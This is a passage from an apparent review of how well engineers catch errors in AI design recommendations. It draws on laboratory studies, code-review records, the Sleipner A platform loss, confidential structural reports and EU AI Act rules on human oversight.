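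Review by a colleague may or may not reduce the number of errors that get through. If two engineers each miss 30% of errors, check independently and can each stop the design, 9% of errors get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If the second engineer approves whatever the first has approved, 30% still get through. Real reviews fall between these two cases, because both engineers may read the same AI summary and trust the same software.

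The experiments give little reason to expect the full benefit of using more than one reviewer. Stein cites evidence that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag, and suggests that each reviewer may assume someone else has checked. Having two people search together was another of the seven attempts that failed to help with rare targets.

Pooling separate judgements works better, but it can fail when individuals miss most of the targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined the answers of several people who had labelled the same images. The combined answers generally contained fewer errors, but they still missed targets more often when targets were rare. In one experiment, when only 10% of images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining their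 answers raised the miss rate. If each person has a miss rate of *m*, a majority vote of three independent people has a miss rate of 3*m*² − 2*m*³, so a 30% miss rate falls to 22% but a 60% miss rate rises to 65%. A design review that lets any one engineer reject a part avoids this problem, but it leads to more needless rejections.

### Knowing the project

Laboratory participants get a short brief and have no history with the part. An engineer on the project may know that the last bracket cracked at the same corner, or that the customer changed the engine in March. Engineers at work should therefore be better at finding faults that depend on context, which a stranger could not find however carefully they checked. In the ship's engine task, remembering that ships roll was enough to reveal a missing load.

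Familiarity with a project can also make checking worse, because an engineer who misread the brief would repeat the mistake, while a newcomer might spot it. None of the experiments compared people who knew a project with equally skilled people who didn't, so the size of either effect is a guess.

### Months of habit

Most participants use an AI tool for an hour or two, whereas engineers use one for years, and over that time their checking and their skills may both change. Claims about these changes often mix measurement with prediction.

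The best-known measurement of professionals' unaided performance after the introduction of AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. They also did not measure how well the doctors checked the AI.

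The randomised GPT-4 trial mentioned earlier gives firmer evidence about cause, but its participants, nearly 1,000 high school students, were still learning. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without it, according to Apostolakis and colleagues. The students may never have acquired the skill, which is a different problem from an experienced engineer losing it.

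In engineering, the measured changes are mostly in how often people use AI and how confident they are. During one semester of the Boston mechanics course, the share of students who used language models for the subject at least weekly rose from 37% to 51%. At the end, 84.2% agreed that they could judge whether an AI-generated solution was correct. Nobody tested whether they could, or whether they checked solutions less in May than in January.

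The rest is conjecture, though some of it is quite persuasive. Stein argues that reviewers who use a reliable tool for months will come to assume that nothing is wrong when it flags no problem. He also argues that staff will forget how to do the routine checks the tool has taken over, a worry similar to Prevatt's about young engineers. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear review is limited because the practice is new. The studies he draws on mostly concern pilots, doctors and others who make decisions in seconds or minutes.

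Habit could also improve checking. An engineer who has used the same software for two years may have learned that it always underestimates stress near welds. Similarly, the spacecraft students checked better after they had seen the aid fail. But engineers have few chances to learn this way from a tool that rarely fails. Habit more likely makes checking worse at work than in the laboratory, though this is an inference from skill in other fields.

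| Difference from the workplace | How laboratory checking probably looks compared with workplace checking | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are more common | Better | Fairly strong for visual search, indirect for design review |
| Planted errors differ from those of current models | Unknown | Good evidence that models make other kinds of error, none on how well engineers catch them |
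| Stakes are lower | Worse | Weak and mixed |
| Decisions take minutes | Unknown | Weak |
| People know that someone is testing them | Better | Weak, because no study separates it from prevalence and stakes |
| Fewer tools are available | Worse | Good for what the tools can detect, none on whether engineers use them |
| People usually work alone | Worse if colleagues check independently, otherwise little different | Moderate for simple tasks, indirect for design review |
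| People don't know the project | Worse for faults that depend on context | Very weak |
| Use lasts hours instead of months | Better | Some measured loss of skill in medicine, conjecture for checking in engineering |

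## Evidence from engineering workplaces: interviews, records and accident reports

Studies in workplaces observe engineers with their real tools, deadlines and habits, but researchers haven't planted the errors, so they rarely know which recommendations were wrong. Interviews can reveal how engineers believe they check and which safeguards they rely on. Records of software development show how often someone reviewed a change, but not how well they reviewed it. Accident reports start from a known error and trace how it got past the people who could have caught it.

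### Chip designers who count on later checks

Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Context*, interviewed 17 engineers at a large chip company about generative AI. All five researchers worked at Intel, and one of their categories, "Intel-specific language", suggests that the company was also Intel. Ten engineers worked on hardware and seven on software, and all had advanced degrees and at least a year in their current job. The engineers used the company's own chatbots, then about six months old, for tasks such as looking up commands, writing short pieces of code and explaining error messages.

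The researchers chose only heavy users, whose chatbots had produced more than 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the previous 30 days. This would have excluded engineers who had tried a chatbot, found mistakes and given up, so engineers as a whole were probably less content with the tools than the interviews suggest. Interviewees may also have been reluctant to tell researchers from their own company that they had skipped a check.

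Seven engineers gave opinions on accuracy, but none saw inaccuracy as a reason not to use the tools. Moss and colleagues had expected accuracy to be the main worry. One hardware engineer called it "critical" but accepted that AI makes things up, and saw that as the time to use "my own brain".

Engineers complained more about other problems. Eleven said that the chatbots misread documents, for example by taking a value from the wrong cell of a table. Nine found the answers too generic, and six reported trouble with numerical operations such as converting between number formats. Moss and colleagues treat these problems as separate from inaccuracy, which helps explain why they concluded that accuracy was a secondary concern. But an engineer who asks for the strength of an alloy and gets the figure from the next row has received a wrong recommendation. The engineers could also report only the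 errors they noticed. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, so the more lasting finding is how the engineers dealt with them.

The engineers were calm about errors because they expected later checks to catch them. Colleagues review code, and automated tests run each piece of it. In chip design, verification takes up more than half of the development effort. Many engineers also kept the AI's contributions small enough to check, asking for one function or 10 to 20 lines at a time and testing the result before moving on. An engineer with a generative design tool can't easily do this, because the tool returns a whole part, such as a bracket.

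Relying on later checks is reasonable as long as the earlier ones continue. Suppose an engineer misses 30% of the AI's errors and the tests miss 10% of those, so 3% get through. If the engineer stops checking because the tests are so good, 10% will get through. Moss and colleagues advise firms to keep their established checks from weakening as AI use grows.

Eight of the 17 engineers doubted that a novice would be good at spotting the AI's errors. All the interviewees were mid-career or more senior, so they were judging other people's ability rather than their own. The mammogram experiment supports the doubts about novices, but wrong advice also misled many of the senior radiologists. Nobody tested how well these engineers could spot the AI's errors themselves.

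### Opinions from other branches of engineering

There appears to be no comparable interview study of how mechanical, civil or structural engineers check AI recommendations. Their professional bodies and universities have published mostly opinion. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) reports that engineers are turning to AI more often and urges them to be vigilant about the risks. *Friend or foe?* (Jones, 2025) summarises a discussion of those risks hosted in June 2025 by the Institution of Structural Engineers, a British professional body. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) argues that engineers may misuse AI without bad intent, by relying on it too much when time or money is short. This is plausible, but it is not based on any measurement of engineers under pressure.

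Prevatt discussed AI informally with senior engineers in universities and practice. They saw it as another tool, like the slide rule or finite element software, that must not replace independent judgement. Prevatt does not say how many engineers there were or how they check an AI's output.

The most revealing remark comes from IStructE's *Can you trust your AI assistant?*, on the structural engineers' own website. The writer admits to a tendency to trust AI output implicitly and to lose the ability to think beyond the answer provided, and compares this to being given the answer to a difficult maths problem. This is a good description of automation bias. It comes from only one person, but people have little reason to invent such a weakness and some reason to exaggerate how carefully they check.

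### Twice as many changes, less human review

Software companies automatically record who proposed each code change, who reviewed it and whether anyone later undid it. This makes software the best-recorded example of what happens to checking when AI greatly increases the amount of work to check.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller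 pieces.

Across the company, the number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The table shows how reviewing changed.

| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end. If the percentages apply to the same two periods, the number with written comments from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

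Human reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment, both before and after. The record of a silent approval does not show how much of the change the reviewer had read. Similarly, the log of opened readings in the spacecraft experiments did not show whether the students had taken them in.

He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The AI-written changes were about as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments, so greater trust in AI-written code does not seem to explain why review became thinner. Review became thinner for all code, which suggests that the volume of code was the cause. The company also chose to send many changes through AI review and automatic approval.

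Other records suggest that AI-written code changes get less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable trace of AI, and the rate for changes with such a trace was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI changes and to 46% for the others.

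Longer changes could explain part of that fall. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on each change while the median change grew from 35 lines to 61, as it did at He's company, comments per line would drop to 57% of their old level. The actual drop was larger, which suggests that reviewers also wrote fewer comments on each change, unless changes in these organisations grew more than those at He's company.

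*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that most changes people made with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code, who probably knew it least, had these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes made without AI. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a record, so these findings may understate how much checking took place.

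### Why a revert rate is not a miss rate

Despite the thinner review at He's company, the share of changes that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. It would be easy to conclude that people were still catching as many errors as before. But a fault that reviewers miss leads to a revert only if someone later notices it and chooses to undo the change rather than repair it. Suppose that a share *π* of changes is faulty, reviewers miss a share *m* of the faulty ones, and developers later revert a share *d* of those they missed. When faults are uncommon:

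revert rate ≈ *π* × *m* × *d*

If 10% of changes are faulty, reviewers miss 20% of the faulty ones, and developers later revert half of those missed, the revert rate is about 1%. If a better AI then halves the share of faulty changes to 5%, but hurried reviewers miss 40% of them, the revert rate is still about 1%, although the miss rate has doubled. The revert rate would fall if developers read less of the code and so noticed fewer of the faults already in it.

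Rapid growth in output also makes the revert rate look lower. Developers revert a change some time after making it, so some of this month's reverts come from last month's smaller output, but the calculation divides them all by this month's larger output. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while total changes per developer rose to about 1.8 times theirs.

He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. In that time, the change's author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. They call this evidence suggestive because they could not tell whether a fix was to the same file as the AI-written change. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, which seems fair, but acknowledge that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or code that will be hard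 to maintain.

The comparison is much weaker for structures. A software company can test a change automatically, release it the same day and undo it in minutes if customers complain. A weak beam can look perfectly sound for decades. If it will fail only under a load that has a 2% chance of occurring in any year, the chance that the fault shows itself within ten years is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If a firm had designed many such beams, about 82% of them would still be standing after ten years, and the firm might take this as proof that its checking worked. Correcting the fault would mean strengthening or replacing the beam.

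A software company may also be right to review less, because its mistakes are easy to undo. A bridge designer has good reason not to copy it, so the fall in review at He's company doesn't mean that review will fall similarly in bridge design. The imbalance between output and reviewers is more likely to occur there too. If generative tools triple the number of designs and a firm has only 50% more reviewers, each design will get less review time unless the firm limits what it accepts for review.

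### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of the Norwegian gas platform Sleipner A sank in a fjord near Stavanger during a test. All 22 people on board escaped. The structure had cost $180 million, and the total loss was about $700 million. The engineers had relied on computer analysis, though not AI, to decide how strong the walls had to be and which places needed a closer look.

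Wackers (2004) explains in *Resonating Cultures* that there was no public inquiry because nobody died and the sea was not polluted. The evidence comes from investigations by the owner, Statoil, and the builder, Norwegian Contractors, and from later technical studies. The firm that designed the reinforcement commissioned one of these studies, *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000), so it was not wholly independent. The accounts nevertheless agree on the main technical facts.

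The base was 110 metres high and had 24 hollow concrete cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts. Small triangular gaps between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with seawater. As the crew lowered the base, the water pressed harder on the tricell walls. About five metres before the planned depth, a wall cracked and water poured into a shaft faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank within 18 minutes.

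The first error was in the finite element analysis, which divided the structure into about 23,000 pieces. Statoil found that the analysis calculated shear forces at the ends of the tricell walls at only 53% of their correct value, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991). Shear forces push one part of a wall sideways past the next. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, also reports that the analysis underestimated these forces by 47%.

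The inaccurate model resulted from a sensible attempt to save weight. The team had thinned the walls and then found them too long for their thickness, so it filled in the sharp corners of the tricells to shorten the walls. This reduced the number of pieces across each wall in the model from six to four. The engineers thought the change would not affect accuracy, and learned only after the accident that they should have kept six.

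The second error overstated the wall's strength, because the design formulas exaggerated how much compression along the wall would help it resist shear. Formulas of this type predicted that the wall would fail under 120 metres of water, but it failed under about 65. It was meant to withstand 70 metres with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should have held up to 105.

The third problem was the arrangement of the steel. The wall had horizontal and vertical bars near each face, but the steel ties that would have helped it resist shear stopped just below the place where it failed. A straight steel bar about a metre long ran across the corner. Collins and colleagues calculated that continuing the ties, or making the bar half a metre longer, would have let the wall resist about 20 metres more water. The platform would then have survived the test, though with less than the intended safety margin.

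### The checks that Sleipner A passed

The design went through internal reviews, an outside verifier called Veritec and a formal quality assurance system that Statoil had audited. Veritec expressed concern about long, narrow pieces in the computer model. In response, two consultants reviewed the irregular pieces and proposed correcting some, but the team did not change those in the tricell walls.

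The team had grounds for this decision. The angles of the pieces were well within the 45 degrees of distortion listed as acceptable in a handbook for the software, and similar pieces had passed review on an earlier platform. The reviewers' concern was relevant, but the team's answer addressed a slightly different one. The handbook's limit was for angles, whereas Veritec was worried about length and narrowness, and the pieces on the earlier platform were in the domes on top of the cells, not in the tricell walls.

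Other checks depended on what the reviewers saw. Veritec examined only the documents that Statoil selected. The printed report on the analysis contained only some of the results, and many of the others went directly to the program that determined the reinforcement, as data files.

The software also determined which places engineers checked by hand. It could examine several thousand places under several hundred load combinations, and it listed the critical ones. Because it underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength, it left the ends of the tricell walls off the list. An engineer could have checked every listed place perfectly and still missed the fault. This was an omission error, and a second reviewer with the same list would have made it too.

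According to Wackers, someone at the firm that designed the reinforcement proposed a minimum amount of steel at every level, whatever the computer calculated. The engineers rejected this possible safeguard partly because of cost, weight and lack of space, and partly because they trusted the computer's results.

### The calculation that would have exposed the error

The shear at the end of the wall takes one line to calculate. Water presses evenly on a wall of length *L* with pressure *p*, and the wall has a support at each end. By symmetry, each support carries half of the force. For every metre of the wall's height, the shear at each end is therefore:

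*V* = *pL* / 2

NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a training exercise from an international association for engineering analysis, uses a simplified tricell with a wall five metres long. At a depth of 70 metres, the water pressure is about 700 kilonewtons per square metre, so the shear is about 1,750 kilonewtons per metre of height. An analysis that found only 53% of this would give about 930. The difference is too big to blame on a rough estimate, because this force depends only on the pressure and the length, not on how stiff the concrete is or how finely the model is divided.

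NAFEMS concludes that the engineers apparently did not do this check for the original platform. Statoil's investigators also found that the design had relied on the computer results with few independent evaluations.

The calculation alone might not have saved the platform, because it gives only the force on the wall, and the wall's strength still has to come from the design formulas. If the 120-metre prediction used the correct force, the wall would still have appeared strong enough for the 105 metres required. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. But an engineer who found that the computer had underestimated the force by almost half would presumably have re-examined the whole design of that wall.

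For the replacement, the engineers returned to the hand methods they had used for the first platforms of this kind 20 years earlier. According to Collins and colleagues, the engineers had designed the whole structure by hand, and most of it had been built, by the time the new computer results were ready. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) calls for teaching to put renewed emphasis on a basic understanding of structural mechanics.

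### Was it easy to see?

After the accident, a professor of marine engineering told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were wrong. But Wackers argues that there was "no error" in the work as the engineers experienced it. They made a series of reasonable improvements that passed every review, and investigators who knew which wall had failed later picked out the choices that led to the failure.

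Nobody could have checked several thousand places by hand with equal care, and a reader who already knows which one mattered will underestimate how hard it was to pick out. The same caution applies to all accident reports. But Wackers drew partly on interviews with the engineers and on a report in which the design team defended itself against accusations, so this account may be too kind to them.

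Wackers's own evidence also weakens the argument. In the 1970s, the same builder found cracks in the tricell corners of an earlier platform, Statfjord A, and changed the shape of the corners and added bent steel bars to stop the cracking. Sleipner A's engineers first drew the same bent bars, then replaced them with straight ones. Even if they had no reason to suspect the pieces of their computer model, they had reason to check the tricell corners by hand calculation.

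### Confidential reports of unchecked software

Most engineering mistakes never lead to a disaster that anyone investigates. CROSS, a British scheme, lets professionals report structural and fire safety problems confidentially and publishes the reports without names. It has published more than 1,000 reports over 20 years. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) lists poor quality assurance and checking among the recurring problems.

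A recent report describes a failure similar to that of Sleipner A, but on a smaller scale. A concrete slab in a house had to carry the upper-floor walls because they did not line up with the walls below. To save time, the designer modelled the brick or block walls as thin concrete ones. The software treated them as stiff beams that helped to carry the load, so it underestimated how much the slab would bend and how much steel it needed. The builders installed less than half the necessary reinforcement, and the slab cracked and needed major strengthening.

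According to Livesey, nobody had checked the idea behind the model, done a basic hand calculation or independently reviewed the model, and no experienced engineer had looked over the final drawings. The software had correctly solved the wrong problem, as it would if it were given a load of 1 g for the Goddard bracket.

Some errors are in the software itself. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes a program whose database had wrong data for a steel section (a standard beam shape). Rerunning the analysis would repeat the error, as would a hand calculation using figures from the same database. A useful check would need a separate source, such as the manufacturer's tables. CROSS's *Risks associated with using outdated design software* (2025) covers a related hazard.

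Unlike most accident reports, confidential reports also include successes. ICE, the Institution of Civil Engineers, retells a 2016 case in which a building control officer, who checks designs for a public authority, noticed a recurring calculation error that turned out to come from a flaw in the design software. The person who reported the case worried that nobody had caught the errors before submitting the design. In a 2017 case, however, nobody noticed before construction that several columns of an eight-storey building were missing from drawings generated from a 3D computer model.

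None of these cases involved AI, as far as the published accounts show. No investigation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced the failure of a structure or machine to an AI design recommendation that an engineer had checked and accepted. This is only slightly reassuring, because the tools are new, weak parts can take years to fail, and an investigator may be unable to tell that a figure in an old calculation came from a chatbot unless the firm kept a record.

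### Errors caught and errors that escaped

Accident reports cannot show how often checking fails, even if the collection is complete, because they leave out the errors that people caught. The table compares two invented firms that each receive 10,000 AI design recommendations.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Caught by checkers | 90 | 10 |
| Missed by checkers | 10 | 10 |
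| Miss rate | 10% | 50% |
| Failures so far | 2 | 2 |

Suppose Firm A and Firm B have each had two failures. Firm A's engineers catch nine out of ten of their software's errors and Firm B's catch half, but Firm B has no more failures than Firm A because its software makes fewer errors. The investigators' reports might still describe the same skipped hand calculation and the same hurried reviewer at both firms.

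The reports also can't show which habits are dangerous. Even if investigators find that nobody did a hand calculation in either case, engineers may have skipped it on most sound designs too. To learn whether skipping it matters, researchers would have to compare how often engineers did the calculation on designs that failed and on similar designs that did not. CROSS reports don't allow that comparison because people choose what to report, and they don't report ordinary slabs that were checked properly.

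## What the evidence means for human oversight in safety-critical engineering

Rules on engineering design usually specify who must approve a design and who is accountable if it fails. None of the rules described below limits the share of errors a checker may miss, or requires anyone to measure it.

### What the rules require of the checker

In the United States, the engineer of record is responsible for the design. *Practical applications of AI in engineering design*, an article in Consulting-Specifying Engineer by two engineers at the consulting firm IMEG, says this responsibility covers every decision, whether or not AI helped with it. The article advises firms to verify the accuracy and source of AI outputs and to let only people make final design decisions, and it relates this advice to the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers. The code forbids engineers to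 sign plans on subjects outside their competence or plans not prepared under their direction and control.

It is debatable whether an engineer who typed in the loads and received a finished bracket design an hour later directed its preparation. An engineer who can explain why the bracket is sound has a better claim to have directed the work than one who can only confirm that the numbers are within limits. Rustell suggests requiring junior engineers to give such an explanation when they review AI outputs.

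The engineer of record's duty protects the public only if that engineer checks carefully and can recognise the faults. Making people accountable reduced errors in some experiments but not among airline pilots, and experience reduced radiologists' errors without eliminating them.

Makers of airborne software follow more detailed rules about their tools. DO-330, a standard from the US aviation body RTCA, describes how to qualify a software tool, which means producing evidence that people can rely on it for a particular job. According to Tan, the level of qualification depends on how the tool could affect the software's development and on how critical the software is. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires qualification only when a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output by the methods in the standard. A developer can therefore avoid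 qualifying a tool by verifying all its output by those methods.

This exemption is sensible if verification catches nearly all of the tool's errors, which is more plausible for a repeatable test than for a person reading the output. The standard also does not apply to a tool that shapes a bracket, because a bracket is not software. Even a qualified tool can produce a misleading result. Tan points out that a solver may compute correctly from a model that does not suit the question, for example because the supports are in the wrong place.

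Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

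Warning users is a weak safeguard on its own. A warning increased checking in the hiring experiment, but many of the spacecraft students followed a wrong diagnosis despite being warned. Students who had seen the aid fail did better, so a provider would probably achieve more by showing users a realistic failure than by describing automation bias in a manual.

### Do the EU rules cover AI design tools?

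Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law in force since 27 July, left the article's wording unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The first of these requirements would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

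AI design tools probably fall outside both groups, although no regulator seems to have ruled on this. Under Annex I, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. A safety component is one that serves to prevent harm, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A generative design tool could endanger people by failing, but it stays in the design office and does not become part of the product it helps design.

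The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, describe a safety component as part of the regulated product. One example is an AI system that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to save fuel. It counts as a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. An AI tool that designed the burner could cause the same accident, but it would not be part of the appliance, and none of the Commission's examples is a design tool.

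There is an argument for the opposite reading. The July law added that AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" count as safety components, without mentioning that they must be part of a product. The European Commission also accepts that an AI system can be high-risk when it is supplied separately or as a remote service. A court could combine these points to treat a design tool as a safety component, but it would have to stretch the ordinary meaning of "component".

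Annex III is even less likely to apply to design software. Its critical infrastructure category covers safety components in the management and operation of services such as road traffic and electricity supply, and software that helps to design a bridge does not manage or operate it. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

Article 14 will mostly not apply directly even to AI inside a machine. The July law moved machinery into the same group of products as cars and aircraft, to which only a few articles of the Act apply directly. Any requirements for human oversight of AI in those products will have to come through each sector's rules.

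Article 4 does apply to a firm that uses an AI design tool today. It requires firms to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with any kind of AI system. Since July, it has stated that firms need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. A short general course might satisfy the requirement but do little to improve checking, since an earlier study found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much. Stein argues that staff need to know where their particular tool is likely to fail, just as nuclear analysts need to know the limits of their safety-analysis software.

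### What a second reviewer adds

Many firms respond to the risk of missed errors by adding a second reviewer. Suppose that an AI tool makes 1,000 design recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer with a miss rate of 30% passes six of the 20. The number left after a second review depends on how often the second reviewer misses errors that the first one missed:

errors left = 20 × (first reviewer's miss rate) × (share of those missed errors that the second also misses)

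| Second reviewer | Share of the six that the second also misses | Errors left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 30% | 1.8 |
| Partly dependent | 70% | 4.2 |
| Approves whatever the first approved | 100% | 6 |

A firm could not tell the first two cases apart by measuring each reviewer separately. A second reviewer who misses 70% of the errors the first missed, and 13% of those the first caught, still misses 30% overall. The firm would have to give both reviewers the same errors and count how many both miss.

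Two people who never speak to each other can still fall short of full independence, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that ten of the 20 errors are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other ten are hard and each reviewer misses 55%. Both reviewers miss 30% overall. Together they leave about three errors (10 × 0.05² + 10 × 0.55² = 3.05) instead of 1.8, because the errors that get past the first reviewer are mostly hard ones. In general:

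share that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate between errors

Shared information increases the variance in how hard errors are to find, because it makes some errors hard for everybody. If two engineers work from a brief with the wrong load, neither can find the mistake by comparing the design with the brief.

Seeing the same AI output also makes reviewers less independent. Stein describes how people search less widely for other explanations once an automated system has suggested one. Two reviewers who start from the same AI summary may therefore examine the same places and ignore the same others. If the second reviewer can also see the first one's approval, they have a further reason to look less hard.

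Using a second AI model as the reviewer does not guarantee independence either. Tan cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

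Adding reviewers reduces errors slowly when their reviews overlap this much. If each additional reviewer misses 70% of the remaining errors, it takes four of them to get below the 1.8 errors that one independent colleague would leave (6 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 1.4). Four is probably an underestimate, because the errors that remain after each review tend to be harder to see.

A second review also leads to more sound designs being rejected. Suppose that each reviewer needlessly rejects 5% of the 980 sound recommendations, and that these mistakes are unrelated. The second reviewer then rejects about 47 that the first had passed. This is 11 needless rejections for each extra error caught if the second reviewer misses errors independently of the first, and 26 if the second misses 70% of what the first missed.

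Some AI systems identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Article 14 of the AI Act requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately verify a match from such a system before anyone acts on it. Separate verification prevents one person from copying the other, but both may still make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred photograph.

### Recalculation, automatic checks and physical tests

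Two checks are more likely to be independent if they use different information or methods. The table shows three such checks applied to faults that could occur in the Goddard bracket.

| Check | The engineer types 1 g instead of 10 g | A strut blocks the light path | The brief gives the wrong load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculating the stress from the brief | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
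| Automatic check against a written specification | Catches it if the specification includes the load | Catches it if the specification includes the light path | Misses it |
| Load test of the real part | Catches it if the test load comes from the brief | Misses it | Misses it |

All three checks miss the wrong load in the brief. Somebody who knows the project has to question it.

An engineer who recalculates independently starts from the brief and does not use the AI's model. A rough hand estimate takes minutes and can reveal a gross error, and it would have revealed the one in the force on Sleipner A's wall. A full second design takes much longer, about two days' work for two experts in the Goddard case. Stein therefore recommends an independent assessment only where an undetected AI error would be serious enough to justify the work. Most of the evidence for recalculation comes from reports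 of accidents where nobody had recalculated, so the share of errors it catches is unknown.

Automatic checks use deterministic tools, which always give the same answer for the same input. They work as well on the thousandth design as on the first, and they cost little to run. They are central to Tan's framework, published in October 2026, which divides an engineering job into small units of work and assigns each unit one of six arrangements. The table shows how Tan applied these arrangements to the 17 units of the wing spar analysis.

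| Arrangement | What it guarantees, if the conditions for it hold | Units in the wing spar analysis |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic check admits or rejects the AI's work | Admitted work meets the written specification | 1 |
| A statistical check admits or rejects it | The error rate among admitted work stays below a set limit, for one type of recurring job | 0 |
| A person accepts or rejects the AI's draft | An authorised person accepted it | 4 |
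| A person does the work with advice from AI | An authorised person did it | 6 |
| An established tool does the work | No AI output replaces the tool's result | 6 |
| People work without AI | No AI output contributes | 0 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program that defines the spar's shape, which was the only unit with an automatic check. Tan first tried the check on 32 test cases, including versions of a sound design with deliberate faults, and it made the right decision every time. The AI's spar then passed all 23 geometric and validity checks on the first attempt. If it had failed three times, an engineer would have written the program instead, subject to the same check. Tan acknowledges that one success does not show how often the AI would succeed.

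An automatic check cannot test anything that its authors left out of the specification. Tan derives a formula for whether designs improve when a firm puts such a check in front of AI-generated work:

improvement ≥ *P* × (*q* − *e* − *g*)

The improvement is the rise in the share of designs that meet the real requirement. *P* is the share of AI designs that the check accepts, and *q* is the error rate the old process would have had on those jobs. Among the accepted designs, *e* is the share that fail the written specification, and *g* is the share that meet it but fail the real requirement. The formula assumes that the firm handles rejected designs as well as it did before.

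Suppose the check passes 80% of the designs, the old process would have got 3% of those jobs wrong, and the check never passes a design that breaks the specification. If 1% of the passed designs fail the real requirement because the specification is incomplete, the share of good designs rises by 1.6 percentage points (0.8 × 2%). If 4% do, it falls by 0.8 points, even though the check works perfectly. The main burden of this arrangement is therefore the engineering time needed to write a complete specification and keep it up to date. The evidence is thin, because Tan tried the framework on one spar and personally made all the human judgements in the study.

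A physical test can reveal faults in the computer model as well as in the design, as one did at Goddard. It gives strong evidence about the tested parts under the tested loads. But a test needs a finished part, and it usually comes late, when changes are expensive. Engineers also can't test a one-off bridge by loading it until it breaks. The ballast test of Sleipner A exposed the weak wall, but it also destroyed the platform.

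### Changing how people review

The other arrangements still have a person do the check, but change the conditions they work under. In a July 2026 paper on automation bias in nuclear risk assessment, Stein recommends several of these, based on research in other fields. Stein did not test them or estimate their costs.

For safety-significant conclusions, Stein wants a qualified reviewer to form an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output. Rustell proposes something similar for graduates, who would do manual checks before seeing the AI's answer so that they learn enough to judge later answers. The second assessment takes extra time. In the experiment with photographs of meals, delaying the advice reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained. No published experiment appears to have tested the method on engineers who check designs.

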